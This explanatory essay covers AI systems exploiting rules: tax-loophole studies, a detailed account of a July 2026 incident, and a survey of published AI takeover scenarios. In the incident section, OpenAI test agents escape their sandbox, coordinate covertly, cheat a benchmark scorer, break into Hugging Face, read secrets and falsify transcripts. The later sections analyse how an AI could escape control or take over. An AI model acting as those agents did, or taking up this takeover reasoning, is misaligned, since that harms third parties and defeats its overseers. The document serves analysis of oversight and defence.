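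One of his examples, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", shows how long it can take to close a loophole. American law treated a company incorporated abroad as foreign, while Irish law could treat a company incorporated in Ireland as foreign if its managers ran it from somewhere else. A company incorporated in Ireland and run from Bermuda could therefore escape tax residence in both Ireland and the United States. An American multinational would give such a company the rights to its technology and have a second Irish company pay the first large royalties. Sending the money through the Netherlands avoided an Irish tax on the payments. In October 2014, the Irish government announced that it would end the arrangement, but it let companies already using it continue for another six years, until the end of 2020.

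Tax authorities can sometimes act much faster. In December 2017, the US Congress limited the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, and some homeowners tried to avoid the limit by paying their 2018 taxes early. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled before the year ended that most of these payments would not qualify. The same law contained a mistake that gave some bereaved military families unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but the IRS could not fix it with a ruling, and Congress took two years to correct it.

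Unlike a computer, which runs a program as written, a judge can disregard a transaction whose only real purpose is to avoid tax. A loophole that fits the wording of the law may therefore fail in court. Many taxpayers accept that risk because they don't expect anyone to check.

### AI and tax law

Language models can find some loopholes, but the published tests do not show them doing so reliably. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models on 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies. For each strategy, the models received the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and had to work out the rest. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7.

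One of o1-preview's strategies seems to be new. At first, a taxpayer owns most of an investment fund that holds two opposite bets, so one gains what the other loses. The fund sells the losing bet and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer, who can use it to reduce tax. Other investors then put in money and take over most of the fund, so when it sells the winning bet, most of the taxable gain goes to them. Both sales take place in the same tax year, which gets around the rule Congress passed to stop people using paired bets this way.

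The models were worse at recognising bad ideas. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that it could not work, three newer models each classified between 12 and 20 of the 36 altered strategies as viable. A company using such a model would need an expert to sort the good strategies from the bad, and many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. But the models all date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones can probably do better.

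Training can also make models better at exploiting rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated sets of rules and trained a model to get the highest score it could within them. For 32 of the simulations, they used real regulations without the amendments that regulators had later made to close loopholes. No one told the model to look for loopholes, but it found 61% of the loopholes those amendments had closed. Each time it found one, the researchers added a rule against it, but the model kept finding subtler ones.

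These simulations give an AI the same advantages that AlphaGo Zero had in Go, but they are a poor copy of a real government because another language model determines the result of each move. The historical loopholes also appeared in news reports and policy documents, so the model may have memorised some of them. Without any training, it found 54% of them when the researchers asked for the same number of strategies.

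Defenders can use the same methods. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes translating tax law into a formal language so that a planning program can search it for loopholes. A legislature could use such a tool to test a bill before passing it. Schneier's introduction to "The Coming AI Hackers", published by the Belfer Center, warns that the transition to such testing would be dangerous for software, because programs already in use would be vulnerable and hard to fix. Tax law has the same problem, because hundreds of thousands of pages are already in force.

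Tax authorities also have to notice when someone uses a loophole, because penalties can't deter behaviour that no one detects. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find some hacks too complicated for people to recognise. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 AI applications, up from 10 in 2022, although most were still in development. The agency lost about a quarter of its workforce between January and May 2025, including 63 people who had worked on AI.

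Better detection would help least with loopholes that legislators created on purpose. The 2017 tax law included a special break for oil and gas partnerships, and Schneier attributes such provisions to lobbying. An AI checking the bill could have pointed out the break, but the people who wanted it already knew about it.

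## The Hugging Face intrusion and the response to it

Tax authorities don't know how many loopholes they have missed, so it is hard to say how quickly they notice one. Computer intrusions are easier to time because computers keep logs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies published dated accounts that show how long each took to notice the agents, stop them and work out whose they were.

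### From the first messages to the lawsuit

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Day 0 is the day the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

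| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | −60 | Agents in training start leaving each other messages on a shared OpenAI server |
| 26 May | −46 | Agents get around OpenAI's controls and reach the internet |
| 27 June | −14 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the agents, but OpenAI lets the test continue |
| 5 July | −6 | OpenAI takes the server offline after the agents' activity crashes it |
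| 8 July | −3 | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July | 0 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | 2 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | 8 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
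| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 25 July | 14 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 26 August | 46 | OpenAI and a team of outside researchers publish their reports |
| 10 September | 61 | News breaks of a US Senate investigation |
| 16 November | 128 | California sues OpenAI |

### What the agents were after

The outside researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

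Many of these agents had been told to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited, so they looked for a way to cheat on ExploitGym. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected the automated scorer to read their records and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never included a check of the records, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

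Hugging Face instead describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, in a summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, which fits either account. METR's account has better evidence, since Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions, while Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. Those transcripts also contradict an early report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", because they show that agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

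The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. The agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, although only on a small scale. METR has since said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

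### Who noticed, and how soon

Two other episodes put these response times in context. In June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took months to discover this and notify the Australian government. California also alleges in its lawsuit that on 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested that claim yet.

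| Episode | Who noticed | Time until they noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Months, including the time to notify the government | Not OpenAI's response, which came too late |
| OpenAI's server, from 26 June | OpenAI | About a day | The server crashed a week later, and OpenAI took it offline |
| OpenAI's rebuilt server, from 8 July | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |
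| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | Two and a half days at most | Hugging Face cut off access |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September (alleged) | OpenAI | Minutes | Staff intervened after two more hours |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems well before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. This is surprising, because OpenAI ran the agents and could read their reasoning. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the importance of the messages in early July. The test probably made this worse, because staff who expect agents to attack things can easily dismiss an alert about an attack.

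On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, it got in touch again about some Hugging Face passwords and keys that its agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI learned, by accident, that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

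Hugging Face did better, but still suffered serious losses. According to Willison, the agents went from their first foothold to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. They also copied private source code. The attack took place over a weekend, and according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring connected the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call. That would explain why the company later changed its system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

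Hugging Face may also deserve only part of the credit for ending the attack. Activity on the agents' message board peaked on 11 July, and many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped. The company's response did matter, because the remaining agents were still copying data on 13 July.

OpenAI's delay on 19 July is easier to measure because its report gives times to the minute. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets and created an administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, they also solved one of the security problems OpenAI had assigned them.

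### Investigators, senators and courts

Public institutions took much longer to respond. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the agents' behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate enquiries from other senators. If California's account is right, another agent escaped eleven days before Hawley's deadline.

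It is also unclear which laws apply. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. A reader replied that prosecutors proved intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

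California avoids this problem by suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. It seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, plus penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each entity would owe at most $200,000. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so the court order could matter much more.

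Legislation was even further off. On 18 November, Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, was still urging Congress to pass a law on AI safety threats. She planned an early hearing on AI risks in the new Congress, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

The job of senators and judges is to make future intrusions less likely, not to stop one in progress, so it is fairer to compare their speed with the time between incidents than with the length of one attack. They look slow even by that standard, because AI companies train new models every few months.

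### What would change with a more capable system

The July agents were far from superintelligent. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* says the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could also have found and used them. The agents stood out for the number of attempts they made. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere, and the successful ones were hard to pick out among the failures. A more skilled attacker would need fewer attempts and might set off fewer alarms.

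Defenders can use AI too, as Barak and Edelman expect, and Hugging Face used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. But safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Defenders with access to good AI may still be slower than attackers if nobody has arranged for them to use it in an emergency.

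Some of the delays had little to do with intelligence on either side. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and chose not to act. On 20 September, according to the complaint, the company detected the escape within minutes but had no automatic way to stop the run. An automatic cutoff would have prevented most of the two-hour delay, however intelligent the agent was. The July response times therefore reflect poor preparation by the companies rather than a fixed human limit, and at least some of the remedies are simple.

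Recovery is harder to count on. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and keys, and found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets on its site. But the agents had not tried to do lasting damage. An employee who helped write the company's timeline told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI could also end the danger by switching the agents off, because they ran on its own computers. If a more capable system copied itself to computers its developer did not control, shutting down the original would not be enough.

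Investigators also relied on records that the agents had left mostly intact. The agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, but they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not the investigators. A system that was better at falsifying records and had a reason to mislead investigators could leave a company unsure whether it had found everything the system had done.

Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents aimed to gain power over society. A more capable system might have that aim, but greater ability would not by itself produce it. More worryingly, the agents did not need such a goal to take control of other people's computers. They did so because it seemed useful for getting a good score on a test. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly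 the last. Whether it will be the last is debatable, since California's complaint already describes a later, smaller incident that OpenAI caught within minutes.

Both companies also had help from organisations the agents had not disrupted. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike. A takeover would require defeating many institutions, perhaps at the same time. If agents had broken into several hundred companies that weekend, there would not have been enough specialists to help them all.

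## Takeover scenarios worked out step by step

OpenAI's agents broke into one company in July 2026 and lost their access within days. Several writers have tried to work out how a more capable AI could go from a break-in like this to lasting power over everyone. Their scenarios differ mainly in what the AI can access at the start, how long it has, what it must build and how people respond.

### Superpowers or sheer numbers

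Many later scenarios start from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "cognitive superpowers": self-improvement, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers if it is far better than people at the task. An AI with the self-improvement superpower can use it to gain the other five.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. At first, the AI needs its programmers' help to improve. It then becomes better at designing AI than they are and improves itself rapidly. Next, it prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate. It acts openly only when it is too strong for anyone to stop.

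One of his illustrations, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies heavily on new technology. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture becomes a primitive machine that can build better machines out of molecules. AI can now predict the shapes of most individual proteins, thanks largely to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, but nobody has built anything like the molecular machine. That doesn't refute the scenario, because its AI is far more capable than AlphaFold, but protein folding was evidently not the hardest step.

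In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs no more capable than skilled people could take over through their numbers. He imagines that around 2036, a developer builds an AI that can do almost any work a person could do remotely on a computer. For the AI's computing needs, he uses a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates them partly by comparison with the human brain.

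Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. With as much computing as it used for training, the developer could therefore run $N$ copies for a year each, where

$$N = \frac{\text{operations used in training}}{\text{operations needed to run one copy for a year}}.$$

Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so a copy needs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a year. The computation used for training would then be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

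Karnofsky estimates that this is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky's AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run computers and build equipment. They might pay or threaten human allies to rent one for them, so that it officially belonged to people. Or they might take over a company's servers and fake evidence that they were still doing the company's work.

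A population of that size would be hard to hide. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and uses roughly a kilowatt, including cooling. The 300 million copies in the example above would need 30 million such chips, which would use 30 gigawatts, about the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. Chips in 2036 will be more efficient, and a headquarters could start small, but most of the copies would have to stay in data centres that people knew about.

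Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs, including those that people rely on for defence, coordinate against humanity. He makes this assumption so that he can ask whether such an attack could succeed before asking why it would happen. But coordination also affects whether the attack could succeed, because if half the AIs stayed loyal, their numbers would help the defenders.

### Borrowing a civilisation

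*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a fictional takeover by an AI called Sable. Sable copies itself out of its developer's computers, gets money and human helpers online, and arranges the release of an engineered virus. The survivors need AI to treat the disease and replace lost workers, so they give it more computers and robots. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares now leads. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

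The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* answers the objection that an AI would first have to grow into a whole civilisation. In it, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* contrasts the ease of copying an AI with the decades it takes to raise and educate a person. The supplement estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running in August 2025. That is about one for every 1,500 in the 300 million example, but it reflects customer demand at the time, not how many copies the training hardware could have run.

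Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on such counts because they don't expect a copy of an AI to resemble a person. Karnofsky's estimate also has a weakness, because developers now get better results by letting models work longer on each problem, which takes more computing. If an AI needs ten times as much computing to do one person's job, the same hardware can replace only a tenth as many people.

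Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use human infrastructure until it can replace it. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. The AI would not have to invent an industrial economy, but it would depend on the human one. Until its own machines can run the power stations, it needs millions of people to keep going to work. An attack that frightened them into staying at home could also shut down the AI.

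### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027, the company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human, at about 50 times human speed. If each copy were only as capable as a human researcher, together they would do the work of 15 million people at that speed.

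Agent-4 does not share its developers' goals. Researchers at the company find evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using the system, knowing that a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind.

The story has two endings. In the first, the committee continues, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor impresses the government, gains more and more authority and directs the building of a robot economy. It also reaches an agreement with China's AI that people on both sides mistake for a genuine peace deal. In mid-2030, a new AI that the two designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second ending, the committee slows down, the company shuts Agent-4 off and its researchers build systems whose reasoning they can read. The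 technology is the same in both endings until the committee decides, so in the story the response of one small institution determines the outcome.

| Scenario | Access at the start | Time | Physical resources | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Its developer's project | Perhaps days to improve itself, then a secret phase of unstated length | New technology, such as molecular machines | People trust the AI until it is too late |
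| Karnofsky | Jobs throughout the economy | Unstated, but long enough to recruit allies and build weapons | Existing servers and robots, then its own factories | People see warning signs but do not stop it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Its developer's computers, then the internet | Minutes to copy itself, much longer to replace human industry | Human infrastructure at first | People do not realise what is happening |
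| *AI 2027*, first ending | A leading company, then the US government | About two and a half years from the successor to the attack | A robot economy that governments help to build | Officials see the evidence but fear losing to China |

A detailed scenario is easier to check than a vague one, but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Takeover could still be much more likely than that, because other scenarios lead to the same result. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledges this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

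AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events that *AI 2027* sets at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. A delay of about a year and a half would matter a lot to anyone preparing for those events, but it is little evidence that they won't happen.

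One measure was how much AI speeds up AI research. An author replying to readers on the AI Futures Project blog suggests that the grading may be too harsh here, because the team overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. The speed-up grew during the year, but only to about the level the team thought it had started from. The author also stresses how uncertain any estimate of the speed-up is. The grading covers the part of the story in which AI improves. It doesn't yet test whether a government would hand over authority or whether an AI could build an army of robots in secret agreement with a rival.

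### Killing everyone and taking control

In 2025, a team of three at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

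They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone or contaminate all the farmland. They also judged that soot from the fires would fall short of the ash thrown up by the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that cut themselves off.

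Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the plastic people make in a year, but to produce the gases, an AI would need a large chemical industry that escaped international monitoring.

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and the ability to carry on after society collapsed. Vermeer calls extinction very hard to achieve but not impossible. According to the report, as covered in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), an AI with enough access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions could cause considerable devastation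 without wiping everyone out.

The study does not show how hard a takeover would be, since an AI could take power without killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes this objection with the example of Rotterdam. German bombing killed about 1,150 people there in May 1940, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country then surrendered.

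That percentage makes conquest look too easy. The Germans could threaten to bomb the next city because they had already invaded with a large army, and an AI without soldiers or robots would need some other threat. But the objection is right about RAND's fourth requirement. An AI that ruled people would not have to survive without them, because it could make them run the power stations. Once in control, it could also take centuries to do whatever it wanted next.

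### Luuk's six conditions

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, asks why a takeover should be fast. He quotes Bostrom's definition of a "fast takeoff", which takes minutes, hours or days, and Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in weeks or less. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides the route from there to catastrophe into six conditions:

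1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe, or it doesn't.
3. If it doesn't, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly or slowly.
4. It turns this knowledge into control quickly or slowly. Control means the actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access.
5. Enough knowledge and enough control together make it capable of catastrophe.
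6. It misuses that capability quickly, eventually or never.

"Quickly" here means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months or years. A fast catastrophe follows if the AI has or quickly gains the knowledge, quickly gains control and quickly misuses that control. Luuk says these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a catastrophe could also happen by accident.

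The conditions can all be met in different ways. A dangerous system, such as a weapon, may already exist, so that an AI only needs to get past a narrow set of permissions. Or everything the AI needs may be digital, so that it can experiment at computer speed. But if it has to invent something physical, Luuk expects the third condition to slow it down, for much the same reason Kelly gives.

His formula for the speed-up comes from a simple model of research. A researcher has a pool of ideas, of which a fraction $r$ would work. With probability $\beta$, the researcher goes straight to the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of choosing an idea that works is therefore

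$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)r.$$

If every test takes the same time, a researcher with a high value $\beta_1$ finds the next success faster than one with a lower value $\beta_2$ by a factor of

$$M = \frac{\pi(\beta_1)}{\pi(\beta_2)}.$$

Luuk sets $\beta$ at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for a "regular" researcher. If half of the ideas work, $M$ is only about 1.7, because even random choices often succeed. If 5% work, $M$ is about 6.2. As the share of ideas that work, $r$, approaches zero, $M$ approaches 0.9/0.1, so the superintelligence is at most 9 times faster.

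To test this, Luuk simulated researchers with 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after making others. He added useless ideas to most versions and ran each one 100 times. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. Some versions also had ten points at which the researcher had to wait for authorisation, which made a digital test take 20 times as long and a physical test 5 times as long.

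| Simulated task | Regular researcher's time | Superintelligence's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little initial knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little initial knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
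| Physical, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk draws a dilemma from the first two rows. A superintelligence has little advantage if the remaining work is easy. Its advantage is larger if the work is hard, but mainly because the regular researcher wastes more time, while the superintelligence takes about as long as before. So a large speed-up doesn't guarantee that anything happens soon, and in the physical cases even the best possible researcher would need 902 units.

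### Cheaper tests and locked gates

The ceiling of 9 is the ratio of two values of $\beta$ that Luuk chose, so it doesn't measure what a superintelligence could do. When he simulated weaker researchers, the ceiling rose to 100 and 1,000.

More importantly, the ceiling depends on Luuk's assumption that a superintelligence can choose better among the available tests but can't invent a faster one. If it found a way to make each test $k$ times faster, the speed-up would be $kM$, so a method ten times faster would raise the ceiling from 9 to 90. In Luuk's own results, the superintelligence finished the digital task about 93 times faster than the physical one, mostly because the tests were faster. An AI that could move its experiments from a laboratory to a computer might therefore gain far more than it could by choosing experiments well.

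AlphaFold did something like this for biology. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years, while AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. But its developers trained it on well over 100,000 structures that other scientists had found by experiment over several decades. Luuk makes a similar point in an appendix, calling fixed test times his model's strongest commitment. People also need time to check a new method against reality before relying on it. This is a good reason to expect a delay before the gains begin, but it doesn't limit how large they eventually become.

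The speed of research also depends on what the AI is testing. Luuk gives drug development as an example of slow research, since clinical trials take years and long-term observation takes decades. But much of that time is spent making sure a drug is safe for patients, a step that someone who wanted to hurt people could skip.

Luuk gives the fall in the superintelligence's speed advantage, from 8.6 to 2.8, as evidence that authorisation delays hold it back disproportionately. That is true in relative terms, but the delays added about 56 units of time to the regular researcher's work and 41 to the superintelligence's. Even with the delays, the superintelligence finished sooner than the regular researcher did without them. The more useful result for defenders is that the delays made the superintelligence take almost five times as long, which would give them more time to notice it.

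The simulated AI also has to wait at every gate, while the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion got around OpenAI's controls. Luuk accepts that gates are useless, and that the outcome depends only on the AI's goals, if every complex system has a flaw that leads to decisive control and a superintelligence is sure to find it. But he denies that superintelligence alone is enough to make this true, because the AI would also need the means to exploit the flaw and enough time to do so before anyone responded. He recommends physical keys and approval by several people, so that fooling one person or breaking into one computer would not be enough.

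### Handing over power without a defeat

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose power without any AI attacking or even planning to, because people may choose to hand it over. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens for too long risks strikes, tax revolts or a mutiny.

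AI could remove those needs one at a time. A company that replaces its managers with AI may earn more, and competitors that keep human managers may go out of business. If most tax revenue then comes from AI companies, the government has less reason to care what other people want. The companies can use their profits to lobby for laws that let AI do still more. Elections and courts might continue but have less and less effect on what happens.

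Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, since rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes often ignore what those citizens want. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Citizens elsewhere might likewise use their votes, while votes still counted, to secure a share of the income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that no single country could easily do this if it meant falling behind its rivals.

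Their scenario avoids most of the obstacles that Luuk describes. The AI doesn't have to get past a gate, because people remove the gate to save money or time. No one has to invent a weapon either. The process could take decades and still end in a takeover, if AIs came to run things and people no longer had a way to take power back.

### A stronger AI with reasons for restraint

Economists have long studied why powerful rulers don't always take everything. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies their explanations to an AI that cares nothing for people. In his example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

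If governments can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to whichever AI takes least. This works only if the AIs compete, and Karnofsky assumes the opposite.

Thompson then removes the rivals. The AI can take everything now and receive $S$, but people then have little reason to produce much, so it gets only $s$ in each later period. Or it can tax them and receive $T$ every period, where $S > T > s$. If $\delta$ is the value it places on a unit of zinc next period compared with a unit now, taxing is at least as good when

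$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta(S-s) \geq S-T.$$

Suppose $S$ is 100, $T$ is 30 and $s$ is 5. The AI then taxes if $\delta$ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. Some researchers recommend training AIs to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more destructive, because its $\delta$ could fall below the level at which it taxes.

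In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce only what they need to live on until the AI paid in advance for more, but billions of them would have to hold out together. According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't escape to a rival, and that the AI is impatient.

A fourth condition, which Thompson largely takes for granted, is that people remain worth taxing. He argues that even an AI better at everything would gain by leaving simple work to people and using its own time for harder tasks. But people need land, food and energy, and the AI might get more zinc by using those resources for machines. In the model, that would raise $s$, the AI's income after taking everything. If $s$ became larger than $T$, the AI would do better to take everything, however patient it was. Something similar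 happened to horses in the United States, whose number fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, although they could still pull carts.

Thompson's argument for restraint therefore fails if institutions no longer need people, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. Even where the argument holds, humanity may lose its power. An AI that let people live fairly well but taxed everyone forever, with no one able to stop it, would still have taken over.

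### Days, years or never

A takeover within days requires the AI to already know enough and to have computer access to something decisive, such as weapons or the systems that run a country. It must also get past any barriers before people respond, and then either keep people working or have machines ready to replace them. In *AI 2027*, the final attack takes only hours, but the AI spends years getting into position, with a lot of human help.

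If the AI has to invent a physical technology or build an industry, a takeover is more likely to take years. Cheaper experiments or a large population of copies could shorten this, but factories and power stations would still take time to build. The outcome would then depend on whether people understood what was happening and agreed to stop it. If they worked together, the AIs Karnofsky describes could succeed on this timescale without being more intelligent than people.

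Takeover will never happen if no capable AI ever pursues or drifts into it. Otherwise, some protection has to hold permanently, such as human approval that an AI can't fake or bypass, or enough loyal AIs to defend people against the others. An approval requirement that stops one system may not stop its successor. Companies and governments also have reasons to remove these requirements. Luuk notes that approvals cause delays and that businesses want their AIs to do more. Each time they give an AI direct control of something important, they shorten the time a takeover would take, even if the AI is no more intelligent than before.

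## Central planning and the limits of computation

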